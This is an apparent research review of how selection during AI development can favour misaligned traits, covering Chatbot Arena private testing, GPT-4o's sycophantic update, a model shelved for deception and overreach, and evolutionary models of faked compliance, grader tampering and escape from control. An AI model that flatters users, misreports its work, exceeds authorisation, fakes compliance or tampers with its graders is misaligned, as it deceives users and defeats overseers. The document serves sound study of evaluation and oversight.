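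These studies compare a test with new items of the same general kind, so they provide little evidence about flaws that all the items share. If a model behaves well only because it recognises the style of an alignment test, it will do just as well on new scenarios in the same style. A test built from a few hundred scenarios would also be far smaller than Roelofs and colleagues recommend, so developers should be cautious about applying the reassuring Kaggle results to alignment tests.

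### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies had tested many unreleased variants there under anonymous names and could choose to publish only the one they preferred. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before its Llama 4 release, and ten from Google. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which also submits models to the leaderboard.

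The best of 27 variants can be expected to score about two standard deviations above their average. That is a gain of 20 points if the variants' measured scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and 100 points if the standard deviation is 50. Singh and colleagues simulated this effect, but their paper gives a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another.

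In a test on the real leaderboard, two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The 17-point gap between the identical copies is within the range of chance, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If those are 95% margins, two identical copies would differ by about 12 points on average, and publishing only the higher score would raise the expected published result by about 6 points.

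LMArena's organisers objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. They estimated the real bias at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would shrink towards zero as new votes came in. They also said their testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that every developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed. In their view, helping developers find their best model is one purpose of a good benchmark.

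New votes solve part of the problem. As they accumulate, a variant that scored well by luck will drop back, and the leaderboard will accurately measure how much voters like it. But new votes can't undo selection for qualities that please voters without making the variant better. If flattering users has a correlation of 0.3 with Arena scores, the top scorer of 27 variants will on average be 0.6 standard deviations more flattering than the rest. Neither side in this dispute measured such traits.

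Singh and colleagues also tested the effect of training on Arena data. When they raised its share of the fine-tuning data from zero to 70%, a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as judge, so the result doesn't show that scores on the Arena itself would rise as much.

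Under the current leaderboard rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), developers may still test several private variants. If a model collected votes before its release, its score remains preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer that wants a score listed before public release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release.

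### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a widely used model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

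OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed review. OpenAI had tested several changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. It then combined them and ran automated evaluations, safety tests and an A/B test, in which a small share of users received the new model and the rest kept the old one. The evaluations generally looked good, and the users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, and no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

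OpenAI's review of GPT-4o used a criterion that was incomplete in three ways. It relied on user approval to measure quality, although people can like a flattering answer that is bad for them. The evaluations did not cover sycophancy, and the observation period was too short. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

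The user trial was also not an independent check, because the A/B test looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, and one of the changes had added a training reward based on the same kind of ratings. If training had taught the model to win approval through flattery, that would have appeared as an improvement in the trial. The expert testers' impressions were more independent, but OpenAI gave them less weight.

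Selection among candidates probably contributed little to the sycophancy, because OpenAI was deciding whether to replace one model with another, not picking the most popular of hundreds. OpenAI says the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Training produced the fault, and OpenAI did not screen it out when deciding whether to release the model.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy. It also said that problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and A/B tests showed high user approval.

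### The rejection of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, partly because of how the model behaved in alignment tests. The model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done, according to a Wall Street Journal report recounted in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). It also tended to go beyond the tasks that users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation or on telling users what work it had done.

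The model had improved in other ways. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that it was less likely to give up when a task became hard. A score that averaged persistence with honesty might have ranked it above its predecessor. Persistence and overreach might also be related, since a model that keeps trying after its authorised methods fail has more chances to use unauthorised ones. If so, selecting only for completed tasks could favour both.

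According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, OpenAI plans to keep the model's base architecture and use further reinforcement learning to develop later GPT-6 models. If the new training starts from a version that doesn't yet have these faults, the result may be close to a new candidate. If OpenAI instead retrains the rejected model until it passes the same tests, passing will be weaker evidence of alignment, and the company will need tests that it didn't use during retraining.

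## Theoretical models of selection over many generations of AI systems

Selection can continue from one AI system to the next if developers build each new system from the last successful one, reusing its weights, data or training methods. There is little direct evidence of how this changes AI systems over many generations, so the debate relies on arguments from biology and on mathematical models.

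### Natural selection or breeding

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin stated three conditions for evolution by natural selection: members of a population vary, variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring inherit some of what made their parents succeed or fail. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that AI development will meet all three. *Evolutionary Pressures*, a page of the AI Safety Book textbook, summarises the reasoning. AI systems differ, partly because customers want different things. Developers copy behaviour that seems useful more often than behaviour that doesn't. Later systems keep traits of earlier ones through copying or learning.

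Hendrycks concluded that competition would favour selfish systems, meaning systems that spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. Animals sometimes evolve to help relatives, or partners who help them in return, but he doubted that such mechanisms would protect people from far more capable systems.

*The Selfish Machine?* (2025), by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, accepts that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions but rejects the conclusion. It argues that the conditions are minimal and that a population can meet them while differing greatly from a typical animal population. Biological evolution works mostly through small, unplanned changes, whereas engineers make large, deliberate changes and can partly foresee the effects. Companies also borrow ideas from competitors, while animals inherit nearly everything from their parents. Borrowing weakens hitchhiking,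 because a useful technique can spread without the other traits of the model that first used it.

Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to the domestication of animals, in which people choose which animals breed. People bred dogs to be friendly and obedient. Boudry suggests in *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* that developers could select AI systems for helpfulness and non-aggression in the same way, even in a highly competitive market.

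This argument is a good reply to the claim that competition must produce selfishness, but it doesn't show that the results will be good, because human choice protects people only to the extent that they can observe what they care about. When breeders select for one trait, correlated traits that they never chose also change. In April 2025, OpenAI wanted a helpful assistant and released one that flattered its users.

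Boudry and Friederich agree with the other side that selection would favour dangerous traits if AI systems "go feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision. In the Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry treats natural selection as a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, in software as well as in nature. He is more sceptical of the better-known argument that any sufficiently intelligent system will seek to preserve itself because survival helps with almost any goal. Much of the disagreement is thus about how much control people will keep, and three models from 2026 differ in their assumptions about this.

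### Beliefs that pass the test

In Eicher's simulation, people fully control selection. Each simulated AI model holds a set of "beliefs", each with an alignment signal $a$ (its effect on the test score) and a value $v$ (its effect on the world). A model's score is an average of the signals of the beliefs that the test questions activate, and its true value is the sum of $v$ over all its beliefs. Softmax selection chooses the parents, and in the simpler versions each child is an exact copy. Eicher ran every setting 50 times.

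A belief counts as deceptive if it raises the score but does harm, so that $a > 0$ and $v < 0$. The formula quoted earlier gives the starting share of such beliefs from the correlation $\rho$ between signal and value. To derive it, write the two quantities, both standard normal, as

$$v = Z_1, \qquad a = \rho Z_1 + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z_2$$

where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent standard normal numbers. On a graph with $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ as its axes, a random belief is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. The deceptive share is therefore the angle of the deceptive region divided by a full circle. With no correlation, the region is a quarter circle, or $\pi/2$ radians. A positive correlation tilts the line $a = 0$ by $\arcsin\rho$ and narrows the region by that angle, so the share is

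$$\frac{\pi/2 - \arcsin\rho}{2\pi} = \frac{1}{4} - \frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}$$

At $\rho = 0.5$, $\arcsin\rho$ is $\pi/6$ and the share is one in six, as mentioned earlier. At $\rho = 0.8$, $\arcsin\rho$ is 0.927 and the share is 10.2%.

Selection can then raise the share of deceptive beliefs. With no correlation, the share rose from 25% to about 35% on average, because selection removed many beliefs with poor signals but could not separate good beliefs from harmful ones among the rest. The average true value ended at about zero. With a perfect correlation, it ended at 0.40 and no deceptive beliefs remained. The final scores were between about 0.39 and 0.43 at every correlation, so a developer who saw only the scores could not have told the best case from the worst.

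Stronger selection (a higher $\beta$) mainly made populations settle sooner, and the final deceptive share stayed between 19% and 21% at every setting. Without mutation, selection can only spread sets of beliefs that were present at the start, so stronger selection mostly leads to one of the same few outcomes sooner.

Eicher also drew beliefs from benign, deceptive and neutral clusters. Benign and deceptive beliefs both had an average signal of 0.7, but their average values were 0.7 and −0.7 respectively. Neutral beliefs averaged 0.2 in signal and 0.1 in value. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the beliefs, about 32% of beliefs were deceptive at the end.

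That comparison exaggerates the increase. The 10% includes only beliefs from the deceptive cluster, while the 32% includes every belief with a positive signal and a negative value, some of which come from the other clusters. Suppose signal and value were independent within each cluster, with standard deviations of 0.5, and the other 90% of beliefs came equally from the benign and neutral clusters. About 24% of all beliefs would then count as deceptive by the broader definition before selection, so selection would have increased the share by about a third rather than tripling it.

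Mutation, which replaced some of a child's beliefs with random ones, gave strong selection more variation to act on. At $\beta = 15$, it raised the average final score from 0.70 to 0.96. True value did not improve; with mutation, it was −0.058 under the weakest selection and −0.083 under the strongest.

Eicher compared several remedies with a baseline. Changing the test to target common deceptive beliefs lowered true value by 0.060 when used alone. Improving the evaluator, which the simulation represents as a gradual rise in the correlation between signal and value, reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered the average score by 0.101. Only combining both remedies with mutation reduced deception without lowering the score. The deceptive share fell by 8.7 points and true value rose by 0.122. Eicher also claims a significant gain in score, but the measured change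 was −0.006, indistinguishable from zero.

Eicher tested the three remedies individually and all together, but not in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three are necessary. A better evaluator plus mutation might be enough. The lower score under a better evaluator doesn't necessarily mean that users are worse off, since a test that stops rewarding harmful beliefs should give lower scores to models that have them. The simulated evaluator improves by assumption, so the result shows, unsurprisingly, that a more accurate test would help, but not how to make one.

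### AI systems that design their successors

In Harris's model, AI programs design the next generation of programs, while people decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive. That amount is the program's fitness. Harris represents the possible designs as an infinite tree in which each program branches into the successors it might design. Unlike biological mutations, which are small and roughly reversible, the changes in this tree never lead back to an earlier design.

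A program's own fitness says little about its long-term success, which depends on what its descendants go on to design. Harris measures this with the lineage exponent. Start with one copy of program $n$, and let $Z_n(s)$ be the size of its lineage after $s$ generations. The lineage exponent is the average growth factor per generation in the long run, if that average settles down:

$$g_n = \lim_{s \to \infty} Z_n(s)^{1/s}$$

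Suppose program A has a fitness of 3, but all the successors it designs have a fitness of 1. Program B has a fitness of 1, and its descendants all have a fitness of 1.2. After one generation, A's lineage is three times as large as B's. But A's lineage then stops growing, and B's is larger from the eighth generation on. The lineage exponents are 1 for A and 1.2 for B.

Fitness does not always rise over time in this model. In the simplest example, every program designs only one kind of successor, which is slightly less fit than its parent. Selection then has no variation to act on, and fitness can fall to zero. If each program must have some minimum chance of designing a successor at least as fit as itself, fitness cannot collapse permanently, but average fitness can still rise and fall forever.

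Harris proved that a stronger condition, called locking, is enough if fitness has an upper limit. Locking requires every program to have at least a probability $\eta$ of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and only copies itself. Average fitness then approaches the highest value that reachable designs attain or come arbitrarily close to.

Suppose that $\eta$ is 10% and the highest reachable fitness is 2. At least a tenth of the offspring of unlocked programs are locked, so the unlocked population can multiply by at most 1.8 per generation, even with a fitness of 2. Locked copies with a fitness of 1.9 multiply by 1.9, so they outgrow the unlocked population, as do locked copies with a fitness of 1.99 or 1.999. Locking has a similar effect to elitism in a genetic algorithm, because it preserves good designs when later ones are worse. It also means that nearly the whole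 population eventually consists of programs that no longer design anything new.

This can fail if fitness has no upper limit. A new design may be so successful that its offspring outnumber all the earlier locked copies, even if most of those offspring don't work. If this keeps happening, useless or harmful programs can remain a large part of the population indefinitely.

High fitness is good for people only if they allocate computing power to the right programs. Harris considers what happens when fitness is the sum of a contribution from real capability and one from deceiving human evaluators:

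$$f = f_C + f_D$$

He assumes that programs inherit capability and deception independently and that any level of one can occur with any level of the other. Under locking and with limited fitness, the contributions of both traits to fitness approach their maximum. For example, if capability can add at most 10 to fitness and deception at most 3, only programs with high levels of both can approach the maximum of 13, so those programs take over.

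This result would change if, for example, every point a program gained through deception lowered its capability by two points. Its total fitness would then be at most $10 - f_D$, and selection would favour no deception. In practice, the outcome depends on whether deceiving evaluators interferes with doing good work or attracts enough punishment to outweigh the benefit.

### Would objective criteria help?

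Harris suggests that people could reduce selection for deception by allocating computing power according to objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement. A program could then gain nothing by charming or misleading a person. He acknowledges that reward hacking would remain.

That exception is serious, because his own proof does not depend on $f_D$ being deception of humans. If $f_D$ is instead points gained by exploiting an automated test, selection maximises both capability and exploitation. Objective scores have led to such exploits many times, as with GenProg's empty lists. The Avida organisms that stopped replicating during tests came closer to deception, although no human judged them.

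More capable systems can also attack the scoring process. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites a capability evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

Objective criteria still have advantages. Developers can repeat an automated test, inspect its code and correct known faults, whereas human susceptibility to flattery is harder to examine and correct. Some objective criteria are also difficult to satisfy dishonestly, such as producing a mathematical proof that a simple program checks line by line. But many qualities people want from AI systems, including honesty with users, have no such check, so a developer who selected only on what can be checked this way would not be selecting for them.

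### Penalties and faked compliance

Lo and Zhao model a population in which some AI systems may escape human control. They call a system aligned if it spends part of its resources on serving people, and self-directed if it spends everything on its own replication. Both terms describe only how a system behaves, not its goals.

While people control replication, they can penalise systems they judge to be self-directed by giving them less computing power or restricting their use. Lo and Zhao compare four types. Self-directed systems risk the penalty, and compliant systems pay a cost $c$ to provide the service. Fakers remain self-directed but pay $c_D$ to appear compliant, and escapers pay $c_E$ to replicate where people can't restrict them. Evaluators misjudge a share $\epsilon$ of the self-directed and compliant systems. If the penalty removes a share $\pi$ of a system's offspring, the growth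 factors, relative to a self-directed system that nobody penalises, are

$$g_S = 1 - (1-\epsilon)\pi, \qquad g_C = (1-c)(1-\epsilon\pi), \qquad g_D = 1-c_D, \qquad g_E = 1-c_E$$

In their example, compliance costs 10% of growth, faking 15% and escaping 20%, and evaluators are wrong 10% of the time.

| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Faking | Escaping | Fastest growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
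| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Self-directed |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Compliant |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Faking |

A weak penalty doesn't make up for the cost of compliance. A very strong one does so much damage to compliant systems that evaluators misjudge that faking becomes the better strategy. Real compliance grows fastest only if

$$\frac{c}{1 - 2\epsilon + c\epsilon} < \pi < \frac{\min(c_D, c_E) - c}{\epsilon(1-c)}$$

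which gives a range from about 0.12 to 0.56 in this example.

The range of penalties that work shrinks to between 0.16 and 0.28 if the evaluators are wrong 20% of the time. No penalty works if they are wrong 30% of the time, or if faking carries no greater disadvantage than complying. If faking instead carries a 20% disadvantage, selection favours compliance under any penalty above 0.12, with no upper limit.

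The upper limit also depends on the assumption that fakers always pass, while one compliant system in ten fails by mistake. That could be realistic if fakers study the test and honest systems don't. But if fakers failed as often as compliant systems, compliance would beat faking at every penalty because it has a lower cost. With the costs in the example, compliance would also beat escaping at every penalty. The warning against strong penalties therefore applies when fakers pass more reliably than compliant systems.

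### After control ends

Compliance that depends on penalties can disappear once the penalties stop. Suppose providing the service reduces growth by 5% per AI generation, people support all systems equally, and shocks are rare. After 50 AI generations, which Lo and Zhao treat as one human generation, the ratio of fully aligned systems to self-directed ones would fall to about 8% of its earlier value ($0.95^{50} \approx 0.077$).

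Lo and Zhao identify one reason that selection might continue to favour some alignment. Copies of a model share weights and infrastructure, so one failure can disable all of them. If people then restore only the systems that helped them, a lineage with no aligned members dies out. Let $p$ be the chance of such a failure in each generation and $x$ the share of a lineage's members that help people. If the lineage can't recover without human help, its long-run growth depends on $x$ through

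$$p \ln x + (1-p)\ln(1 - cx)$$

Setting the slope to zero gives $x = p/c$. If failures occur in 2% of generations and helping reduces growth by 10%, selection favours a lineage in which 20% of members help people. Helping works like insurance, because it slows growth a little in normal times and saves the lineage after a disaster.

This incentive is fragile. If people restore the right systems only 90% of the time, and wrongly restore 10% of the self-directed ones, the favoured share falls to about 8%. The share is zero if accuracy is below 85.5%. Even with perfect accuracy, it is zero if systems can restore themselves about a fifth as well as people can restore them. Lo and Zhao also assume that members of a lineage act independently. If all copies of a model behaved the same way, a mixture would have no advantage, and selection would favour either full alignment or none.

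Selection may favour some alignment, but too little for people to survive alongside a growing AI population. Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts, since many of the quantities are difficult to estimate.

### Which conclusions depend on the assumptions

In all of the models, traits that help AI systems multiply become more common, regardless of how those traits affect people. This follows from the Price equation. The more specific conclusions depend on assumptions that differ between models.

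| Model | Who decides which systems multiply | Source of new designs | Conclusion | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eicher | Evaluators, using a test | None, or random new beliefs | Harmful beliefs with good signals persist | A test that separates them from benign beliefs |
| Harris | People, by allocating computing power | Existing AI systems | Selection maximises both capability and deception | A trade-off between the two, or no locking |
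| Lo and Zhao, with penalties | People, with some systems escaping | None | Only moderate penalties favour compliance | Fakers that fail tests as often as honest systems |
| Lo and Zhao, after control | Restoration by people or by the systems themselves | None | Targeted help can sustain some alignment | Systems that can restore themselves |

None of these models includes borrowing between lineages, which Boudry and Friederich consider an important difference between AI development and natural selection. In Harris's tree, two programs cannot merge, each of Eicher's models has one parent, and Lo and Zhao's types stay separate. If developers often combine the best parts of several systems, harmful traits may be less likely to spread along with useful ones, although a harmful technique that raises scores could spread faster. The models also leave out strategic planning by the AI systems, which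 could make faking easier or tests less informative.

Data on inheritance would help settle how far the biological comparison applies. Developers could measure traits they did not select for, such as flattery or overreach, in a series of models and their successors. If a successor resembles its predecessor in these traits much more than other models of the same period, they persist long enough for repeated selection to change them. If it doesn't, each new round of training largely erases the effect of earlier selection on them.

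Eicher's main quantity is the correlation between test results and true value. Developers could estimate it by comparing candidates' scores with later evidence from ordinary use, such as audited conversations and incident reports. They would need to include rejected candidates, because selection weakens the correlation among the survivors. They would also need many models, because an estimated correlation of 0.5 from 30 models has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.17 to 0.73. By the formula above, the starting share of deceptive beliefs could then be anywhere from 12% to 22%.

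Harris's assumptions are easier to check when a coding agent repeatedly modifies itself and its developers keep every version, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Researchers could use these records to find out how often a new version scores at least as well as its parent, and whether the versions with the most successful descendants had high scores themselves. They could also test whether versions that exploit the scoring are better or worse at honest work. A strong negative relationship between exploiting the scoring and doing honest work well would count against the assumption that selection can maximise both.

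The effect of Lo and Zhao's penalties depends mainly on how much a system loses by complying or by faking, and on how often the test misjudges honest and faking systems. To estimate the error rates, researchers could train some models to comply and others only to appear compliant, then have evaluators test both without knowing which is which. If the faking models passed more often than the honest ones, stronger penalties would favour faking unless developers also improved the test.
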